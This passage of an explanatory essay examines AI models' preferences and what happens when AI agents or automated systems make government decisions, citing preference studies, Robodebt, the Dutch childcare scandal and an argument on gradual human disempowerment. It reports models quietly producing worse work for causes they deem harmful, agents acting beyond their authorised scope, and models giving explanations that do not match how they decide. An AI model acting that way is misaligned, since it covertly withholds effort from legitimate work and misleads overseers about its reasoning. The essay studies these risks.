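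An informal repeat of the test on newer models, quoted in a forum post called *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, looked at race and sex. Only Grok 4 Fast treated the groups roughly equally, and the tester believed that its developer had intended this. If so, other developers could reduce the skew in their models.

### Do the rankings work as motives?

A skewed ranking would be more alarming if it motivated an agent to work harder for some people's benefit than for others'. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They began by repeating the forced choices with religions, countries, animal species and policies. The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so 2026 models have orderly rankings, as earlier models did.

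Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompts presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

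If the rankings worked as motives, the entries written for preferred outcomes would have won clearly more than half the time. Across 8,400 pairs, they won 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance. No combination of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models produced no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing an essay made no difference.

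The panel could recognise better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea stressing the importance of the competition and of performing well, the entries won 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. When they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its entries won 61.2% of the time. So the models could write better on request, but a preferred outcome did not lead them to do so.

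Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings are not desires in the way an animal's are, and that preferences which look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. This is reassuring about an agent that might scheme to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, but less so about the housing office, because a preference can act as a decision criterion without being a motive. An agent that favours fluent writers does not have to want anything or try any harder. It only has to pick one of two applicants, which is much more like the forced choice than the essay competition.

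Other results fit this distinction. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising on donations means choosing between recipients, as officials often do.

Some outcomes do affect a model's effort. When the sponsor in Zhou and Ackerman's competition promised to fund something plainly harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written without any promise, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence and writing quality are different measures, so this need not contradict the null result, but it does mean that four writing tasks are not enough to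 generalise about everything an agent does. Zhou and Ackerman also note that they did not test the most advanced models because of the cost.

A model that does worse work for causes it has learned to treat as harmful could cause trouble in an office, even though it may sound well behaved. If it treated a lawful but unpopular policy as harmful, it might prepare cases under that policy badly without telling anyone, and the manager would be less likely to notice this than a refusal.

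### What models report and what they do

Researchers disagree about stated and revealed preferences partly because they define the terms differently. Mazeika and colleagues call an answer of "A" or "B" a stated preference. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, call very similar answers revealed preferences when the question describes a concrete situation, and use "stated" only for answers about general principles. A finding that stated and revealed preferences differ can therefore mean either that a model's principles don't match its hypothetical choices or that its hypothetical choices don't match what it does when carrying out tasks.

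Gu and colleagues tested models from early 2025 on 23 general questions and several concrete variants of each. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. The probability that a model followed a given principle differed between the general question and the concrete cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These averages probably overstate the inconsistency. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, but in the concrete version the model plays a man called Peter and chooses between two women. A model could answer these differently without contradicting itself.

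In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison, using decisions that resemble professional work. They gave models clinical information about patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, and about children whose fever or crying might have a particular cause. The model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient had the condition.

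The researchers could use these two answers to work out how the model weighed the possible mistakes. Suppose it treats a missed illness as five times as bad as a false alarm, and a deferral as half as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of illness is 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing it, 0.2 × 5 = 1 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 5%, the model should rule it out, because the expected loss of doing so is only 0.25. Given enough cases, a statistical model can work backwards from the decisions to the weights that best explain them. The housing office could do the same with an agent that pays claims, refuses them or refers them to a caseworker, and learn how many wrongly paid claims the agent treats as equal to one wrongly refused.

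Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly what costs they would use, then compared both sets of costs with the decisions.

| Model | Decisions that match the costs it reported | Decisions that match the costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The inferred costs have a built-in advantage because they come from the decisions themselves, but the reported costs did badly even without that comparison. Random guessing among the three options would match a third of the decisions, and the costs GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched fewer. All of the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. An office that asks its agent to explain its priorities could therefore get a clear and sincere-sounding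 answer that doesn't describe how the agent decides.

The inferred penalty for deferring also varied with the prompt. Several models deferred almost every case in some settings. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models became more decisive, even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate and gave it no new information. A manager who adds a risk score to the housing office's files to help the agent judge the facts could also, without realizing it, change how readily the agent asks a caseworker for help.

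Telling the models which costs to use only partly worked. Their decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and in a minority of settings they moved the wrong way. GPT-5's decisions did so in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. More reasoning seems to help, and newer models may follow such instructions better. Still, an office can't assume that an agent will adopt the priorities written in its prompt.

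Models can behave worse or better than their answers suggest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering questions designed to measure preferences than when playing strategic games. By contrast, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word test but did not systematically favour men when selecting candidates for those jobs. A regulator who relied on the word test would have overestimated the bias in the model's selections.

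### The same model, asked another way

An office might also use a model to estimate what a person wants. A letting agent's AI assistant, for example, could read a tenant's description of her ideal flat and compare listings for her. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's estimates of this kind agree with each other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of a user's preferences about flights, flats or hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Others gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to find the two offers equally good.

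The two kinds of answer should be consistent. If one flat is worth $2,500 to the tenant and costs $2,200, and another is worth $2,900 and costs $2,700, she gains $300 by renting the first and $200 by renting the second. The model's answer should therefore be that the second flat would have to be $100 cheaper to be as good a deal as the first. If its answer is that the second flat could cost $50 more, the two methods recommend different flats.

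Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They also allowed each item to have any value, and assumed only that the user's gain is that value minus the price. All six models still gave answers that no set of values could explain, five of them in all nine groups of questions and the sixth, Qwen 3.6, in four. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, but 19% to 45% for hotels. The two methods clearly favoured opposite items in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

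This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that large models' preferences were highly coherent, because the two studies tested different kinds of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models ranked outcomes consistently when asked the same kind of question. Ford and colleagues used a harder test, which was whether amounts stayed consistent across two kinds of question. A person can always rank three flats in the same order and still name inconsistent prices for them. An exchange rate is an amount, so it may be less consistent than the ranking it comes from. However, Ford and colleagues did not test exchange rates. They asked about a described user's preferences, and a model may be worse at estimating someone else's valuations than at applying its own.

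The test also had no human comparison, and people are inconsistent about money too. Some caseworkers might do worse than the models on the same questions. Ford and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing both models and people.

Models' answers to moral questions are similarly unstable, and can change even when the question stays the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an experiment that Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl published in 2025, using two standard dilemmas. In the trolley case, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. In the footbridge case, saving the five means pushing someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. In both cases, models that reason before answering approved of the sacrifice more often than GPT-4o did, as in the original experiment. A developer that switches on reasoning to make an agent more accurate may therefore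 also change its moral judgements.

The rates changed when the same test was repeated. GPT-4o answered yes to the trolley case 41.5% of the time in the original experiment, but 30% in a second experiment with the same model version, prompt and settings. Nine days later the rate had fallen to 14%. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have changed the systems that run the model between the two experiments, which nobody outside the company could check. An office using an AI agent would therefore need to retest it every few months, even if the office's own records showed no changes. In the footbridge case, another model, o3-mini, answered neither yes nor no 89% of the time, so its few clear answers are poor evidence of any criterion.

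### From a test to a real post

None of these experiments put a model in an official's position, with a file, a rulebook, a supervisor and an applicant who can appeal. A rulebook might suppress most of the preferences that appear in hypothetical choices. If the rules say that a family with three children and no home gets the next flat, an agent that follows instructions will give it to them, even if it would have chosen differently in a hypothetical case. Preferences have more influence on the decisions that most need discretion, where the rules don't settle the matter, such as when two families qualify equally or a tenant asks for an exception.

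An agent's ranking of outcomes also does not show how it will pursue them. An agent could have unobjectionable preferences about housing and still read records it had no permission to open. In 2026 developers reported that some agents had acted beyond their authorised scope.

The most useful test for the office would be a version of Yamin and colleagues' test. The office could take several hundred old claims, copy each one, and change only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as spelling or nationality. It could then run both versions through the agent with the same prompts, tools and rules it will have in service. It could also give some of the files to caseworkers, much as researchers have compared models with judges. This would show whether the agent was worse than the staff it was replacing, which most experiments so far cannot show.

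Small preferences would still be hard to find this way. If spelling changes the decision in 2% of claims, a test with 300 pairs of files will find about six changed decisions, and some of those could be due to random variation in the model's answers. In a national system that decides 500,000 claims a year, the same preference would change 10,000 decisions.

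## What changes when AI agents do the work of officials and judges?

A small preference in a model can change thousands of government decisions a year only if a government lets the model make them. Governments have announced many plans to do this but have put far fewer into practice. However, they have used simpler automated systems for decades to decide benefits, fines and care, and courts and public inquiries have examined some of the failures closely. Those records are probably the best evidence of what happens to an institution when a machine takes over an official's work, even though these systems were much cruder than AI agents.

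### Announcements and systems in use

The United Arab Emirates made the most ambitious announcement on 23 April 2026, when its government committed to moving 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the technology. Adoption speed is a proxy, much like files closed per week. A minister can score well by automating the easiest tasks, whether or not decisions improve.

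Most of the progress since then has been organisational. In mid-May the team in charge was still identifying what the shift would require, according to the Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The government launched its first four agents a week later. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them mostly as helping staff with purchasing, tax data checks, customer queries and IT systems. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports a higher target of 75% for the Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, with pilots before any full rollout. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August to launch the project's strategic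 track. The cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*, and a public assistant called Mira should follow in March 2027.

None of these announcements describes an agent that refuses someone a licence or a benefit on its own authority. They also don't specify how to count half of a government's operations. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, told Computer Weekly, in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services. He thought problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

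Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on a government website. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a cabinet minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The decree that appointed the cabinet did not list Diella, but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

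On the public evidence, Diella answers questions on a website and does not yet award contracts. Rama has said he is not delegating final decisions to it, as El País reported in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). Late in 2026 he announced that work could begin on a new electronic procurement system, in which Diella would supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. The government promised that humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. A second system, Gjoni, will join Diella, and Rama says anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, as Albeu reports in *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

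### Where an official's discretion goes

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. Because legislatures write general rules and offices never have enough staff, these workers have to decide which cases deserve time, whose story is credible and when to overlook a missed deadline. Together, these choices are the policy that the public experiences. Lipsky did not admire all of them, because officials also use their discretion to get rid of difficult clients and concentrate on easy ones.

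*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers reduced this discretion in Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials once judged each grant application themselves. Later they typed the student's details into a program that led them to an answer, and eventually the system handled most cases without them. With traffic fines, a camera photographs the number plate, and a computer finds the owner and sends the fine.

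The discretion had moved to the people who designed the system. They had to translate the law into program code, and each choice they made, such as how to define living away from home, settled thousands of cases at once. Bovens and Zouridis worried that these designers were in effect making law, while the usual controls on officials were based on the assumption that the important choices were made case by case.

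A caseworker could quietly excuse a tenant whose report was late because she had been in intensive care. An ordinary automated system would refuse the report because its designer decided in advance to reject all late ones. An AI agent restores some of the lost flexibility, since it can read the hospital's letter and accept it as an excuse. But the standard for a good excuse then comes from the office's prompt and a company's training of the agent, not from a decision by a caseworker or designer. The company may have done that training in another country and without considering housing cases.

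So an agent can move discretion further than Bovens and Zouridis described, out of the state altogether. Officials control only the prompt, and models don't reliably adopt the priorities in a prompt, as Yamin and colleagues found with medical decisions. An auditor can read a line of code that refuses late reports, but she has to infer an agent's criterion for excuses from many decisions because it isn't written down anywhere.

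Rama's defence of Diella depends on moving discretion from officials to software. He describes Albania as "a country of cousins", where everyone knows somebody, and argues that technology can't be swayed by friends or coffees. That is a good argument against letting officials with personal ties award contracts, but it gives little reason to trust whoever builds and runs the system. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on Diella's first anniversary. Diella's own development was not among those tenders, and the investigation was still under way in August 2026. Even so, controlling a system that scores every bid could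 be worth far more than bribing one procurement officer, which might win a single contract.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government tried to find overpayments automatically. It took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

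For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while claiming. The system spreads her A$13,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It demands A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

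Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report on the scheme, explains that many students and part-time workers do not have them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge thought that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. The government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

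Before robodebt, a compliance officer investigated a discrepancy and contacted the person concerned. During the scheme's online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the royal commission quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The debt letters did not explain the basis of the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so people could not tell whether it was wrong.

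If someone failed to explain the discrepancy, the government treated the debt as real. Joel Townsend, director of a university law clinic, told the Law Society Journal in *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* that this put the onus of proof on recipients. That burden turned a bad estimate into a debt. If the agency had needed to prove each overpayment, averaging would have produced a list of people to check, and the student's payslips would have shown that she owed nothing. Instead, anyone who had lost her payslips or never opened the letter was treated as owing the money.

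People in Australia could have stopped the Robodebt scheme. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging people's income might not be lawful. According to royal commission findings quoted by the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the proposal that went to cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the scheme ended.

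The judge in 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. After the royal commission published thousands of documents, claimants used them to allege that particular officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled for up to A$548.5 million, on top of an earlier A$112 million, so no court ruled on that allegation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had promised that the budget package introducing the scheme would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

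For most of its life, Robodebt looks more like a system that served the government against the public than one that went wrong by using debts recovered as a proxy for correct payments. People inside government had warned about the method before the program began, and the program did what its designers had built it to do. Interpreting its instructions more accurately would not have helped.

### Childcare in the Netherlands, home care in Arkansas

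The Dutch tax administration automated a much smaller part of the work. Parents received childcare benefits in advance and had to account for them later. From 2013, the administration used a risk model to score applications and select some for officials to check by hand. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and judged this discriminatory.

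Human officials then applied a harsh rule to the parents they checked. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of her own share of the fees had to repay the entire year's benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might owe all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021. Early counts found about 26,000 affected parents, and later counts were higher.

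In Arkansas, nurses used to visit disabled people at home and judge how many hours of care they needed. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that used questionnaire answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, the journalist Colin Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). The nurse who assessed her could see her condition but could no longer change the hours.

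Lawyers for people who had lost care took the state to court and forced it to explain the calculation. According to Lecher, they learned that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and given hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, mostly too few. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that barred the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. The state's public notice of its new rule had not properly disclosed that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement.

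### How much of this applies to agents?

None of these systems was an AI agent, so they cannot show how often an agent would make mistakes, or which ones. The lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". The royal commission, quoted in iTnews's *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described it as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules. Arkansas used a sorting formula, and the Dutch used a score to choose files.

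An agent might well have avoided some of the worst errors. Given the student's file, a current model would probably detect that her wages stopped halfway through the year. It could have asked Tammy Dobbs what she needed help with and compared her answer with the questionnaire. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that staff contact vulnerable claimants before removing the warning flags on their files, and that no flag expire automatically. An overworked agency may skip such calls, but an agent could make thousands of them cheaply.

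AI agents could either reduce or increase the burden of proof on people who deal with the state. Albania plans to let Diella draw on more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect documents before they bid. An AI agent in a housing office could likewise fetch a tenant's hospital record instead of demanding it from her. But Robodebt also matched official records, and it caused harm by making claimants disprove the matches. Better access to data reduces the claimant's burden only if the office has to settle the doubtful cases. The Human Technology Institute, an Australian research centre, asked for roughly this in *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025), which says that automated systems should not reverse the burden of proof, or make discretionary decisions except in unusual circumstances.

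AI agents may make it harder for people to learn the real reasons for a decision. A Robodebt letter gave no reasons, but a careful reader could at least see that they were missing. An agent can write a fluent, personal explanation for every refusal in seconds, but Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that the explanation might not describe the criterion that produced the refusal. A tenant could then spend her appeal answering an argument that played no part in the decision.

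Agents could also make it harder to determine who is responsible for a decision. When Rama presented Diella, opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if it made a mistake or enabled fraud, and suggested the programmer. The decree names Rama, which partly answers the question. In an ordinary housing office, the manager could plausibly blame the model, and the developer could plausibly blame the manager's prompt. Replacing staff with agents also removes people who might refuse to apply a rule they think is unlawful, as soldiers and police occasionally refuse orders.

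The governments' behavior in these cases carries over best to AI agents. They adopted a method that saved work, let its mistakes fall on people who could not easily object, and defended it after they knew about the mistakes. A more capable machine changes none of the incentives behind this behavior. It may even strengthen them, because a ministry can defend an agent that is right 98% of the time more easily than it could defend averaging.

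### One mistake in every office

Institutions that allow appeals rely on different officials making different mistakes, because an appeal protects someone only if the second official doesn't repeat the first one's error. When the same model, or similar models, make decisions in many places, the same mistake can occur in all of them at once. This is called correlated error.

Suppose a claim is finally rejected only if three reviewers refuse it, and each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse about 125 of every million valid claims (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125). If all three reviewers are the same AI model and it answers consistently, the second and third reviews will repeat the first one's errors, and about 50,000 of every million valid claims will be rejected.

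Using three different models would help only as far as their errors differ, and even a modest overlap would remove most of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose all three models misread the same 1% of valid claims, and their other errors are independent. Each model still refuses 5% of valid claims overall, but about 10,065 in a million now fail at every stage, some 80 times as many as with independent reviewers. Almost all of these come from the shared 1%.

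Such overlap is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared several hundred models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more similar preferences.

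The same calculation gives a different result when three offices each decide on a separate benefit for the same person. Here are the figures for a million people entitled to all three benefits, again with a 5% error rate.

| | Independent errors | Same errors everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Total wrongful refusals | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| People refused at least one benefit | 142,625 | 50,000 |
| People refused all three | 125 | 50,000 |

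When agencies share a model, the total number of mistakes does not increase, but the mistakes affect fewer people, who lose several benefits at once. A family that loses its housing allowance can perhaps manage on child and disability benefits, but a family that loses all three probably can't. If spelling or nationality causes the mistakes, the same people will also face them when they apply for a job or a loan.

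Human officials' errors aren't independent either. They attend the same training, read the same file and hesitate to contradict colleagues. Dutch judges, for example, upheld the same harsh rule for years. No real appeals system reaches the ideal figure of 125, so the fair comparison is between how much AI agents' errors overlap and how much human officials' errors do. A shared mistake also has the advantage of giving many people the same complaint. Australian claimants could bring a class action because the government had used one method on all of them. If 433,000 people had each suffered a different clerk's error, few would have found a lawyer.

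### A model and 31 judges decide the same appeal

Judges have discretion too, and a small experiment suggests that models use it differently. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a fictitious appeal based on a war crimes case (*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, 2016). They varied how sympathetic the defendant was, for reasons that had no bearing on the law, and whether a precedent, an earlier court ruling, supported the conviction. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

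The precedent had no detectable effect on whether the judges upheld the conviction, but who the defendant was changed the rate by about 45 percentage points. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. Human judges, like language models, can therefore give reasons that don't match their decisions.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and compared it with 31 of the judges. Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent closely and was unaffected by sympathy, much like law students who had taken the same test. Posner and Saran tried a range of prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal rules alone.

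The model's handling of sympathy seems better. The differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant, and few people would want a conviction to depend on whether a judge likes the accused. Sympathy is also uneven, since judges may feel it more easily for people who resemble them. Sympathy sometimes alerts a judge to something the rule overlooked, as with the tenant in intensive care, but the experiment was designed to exclude such cases.

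It is harder to say who handled the precedent better. Courts follow precedent so that people can predict the law and similar cases have similar outcomes, and a judge who ignores it substitutes her own policy. But Spamann and Klöhn deliberately chose a weak precedent. An experienced judge may know that the legal system gives such a ruling little weight, while a student or a model may give it more. The evidence doesn't distinguish judges who considered the precedent and found it weak from judges who had already made up their minds about the defendant.

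The comparison involved only 31 judges split across four versions of one unusual case, or about eight per version, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Posner and Saran found a similar pattern with a newer model in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They asked GPT-5 which state's law governed a dispute over a car accident, a question that researchers had earlier put to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. Some judges may have departed from the law to reach a fairer result, but an office or a litigant could not have predicted these departures.

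Whether a formalist agent helps or harms people depends on the rule and on who else can make an exception. Australian law required officials to consider what people actually earned in each fortnight, so an agent that insisted on the text of the law would have rejected averaging, as the tribunals did. In the Netherlands, human judges did the damage by being strict. A strict court does little harm if a caseworker, a tribunal or a minister can still show mercy. But if similar models hold all of those posts and one is strict, the others will be too.

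### The case for letting machines decide

Many claimants never meet the careful official whom most opponents of automated decisions imagine. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, on automated decision-making, repeats the usual argument that automation could make decisions more efficient, accurate and consistent. The argument about consistency is strong. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of United States asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. No defensible theory of discretion explains a gap that large. For a refugee facing the first judge, a machine that granted half of all claims on consistent grounds could be a great improvement.

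The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from bail decisions. In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, based mainly on whether the defendant is likely to return to court or commit a crime in the meantime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model, much simpler than today's language models, to predict this from the records of several hundred thousand New York City defendants (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018).

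When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, so the records include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that chance largely determines which defendants each judge sees. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and let the program choose which of them to jail next, until as many people were jailed as under a strict judge. They then compared the program's choices with the strict judges' results.

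Simulations suggest that the program could have cut crime, which here includes missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants while jailing many who posed much less risk. The gains in a real court might have been smaller.

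Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang later studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), they found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Abolishing discretion would have prevented the majority's mistakes, but it would also have lost the improvements these few judges made.

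Bail decisions suit a machine unusually well, however, because the law requires a fairly narrow prediction, and court records show within months whether a released defendant came back. Anyone can compare the program with the judges on that measure. But the comparison covers only what the records contain, and a judge may also have considered a defendant's job or children, which the program's objective omitted.

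By contrast, no later event will show whether the office was right to excuse the tenant in intensive care, because that depends on how much people value mercy compared with an equal deadline for all. The same is true of how much home care a disabled person deserves, or whether a parent should lose a year of benefits over a missing receipt. A machine can still answer such questions consistently, which alone would be an improvement over the Miami court. But somebody has to choose the answers, and with a program like Robodebt or the Arkansas formula, people could at least find out what had been chosen.

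## Would a state that needs fewer people still answer to them?

Australians could eventually hold their government to account for Robodebt because they had votes, lawyers and courts that ministers obeyed. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments also treat people tolerably because they depend on them. People pay taxes, serve in armies, staff offices and mostly obey the law without being forced to. If AI takes over much of that work, a government could keep all its elections and courts and still have less reason to care how its citizens live.

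### The argument, claim by claim

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep economies and states roughly in line with their wishes partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because they are needed. A government whose people are too sick or too poorly educated to work collects less tax, so it has a reason to build clinics and schools even if nobody marches for them. This unplanned pressure may matter more than elections, and people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

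AI could weaken both kinds of influence. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and a strike would put little pressure on an employer who no longer needed the strikers. AI systems might also be better than people at pursuing whatever an economy or a state already rewards, including things that harm the public.

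Problems can then spread between the economy and the state, because money buys political influence, as it did for tobacco companies, and political influence brings in more money. The paper warns that if the economy, the state and culture all become less responsive to people, the result could be a catastrophe in which people can't command resources or influence anything important, and perhaps can't feed themselves.

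How AI agents would change political institutions depends almost entirely on whether governments respond to people because they need them. The paper examines this need in taxation, the security forces and the law.

### Taxes

Most rich countries raise most of their revenue from taxes on what people earn and buy. Suppose a government collects 100 units a year, 70 of them from these taxes. Ministers would like to close the independent newspapers, and freedom from criticism is worth 5 units to them. But people would respond by emigrating, working less and hiding income, which would cost the government a fifth of those 70 units, or 14, so the ministers leave the newspapers alone. If taxes on AI companies' profits supplied 90 units and people only 10, the same response would cost the government 2 units, less than the 5 that ministers would gain by closing the newspapers.

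The public is just as angry in both cases, but its anger does the government less harm when the government's revenue comes from AI. The example leaves out elections, and a minister who expects to be voted out for closing the newspapers has a good reason to leave them open. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments will likewise have less to lose by weakening citizens' political power.

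### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Even a totalitarian government has so far needed people to staff its security forces, so it can't mistreat the families its soldiers come from too badly, and the soldiers may refuse an order. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the special forces later said he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and had not done so because he thought the order was illegal. Parliament voted against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited that vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had done their duties half-heartedly.

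Refusing an order often fails to stop it. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him and later imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order.

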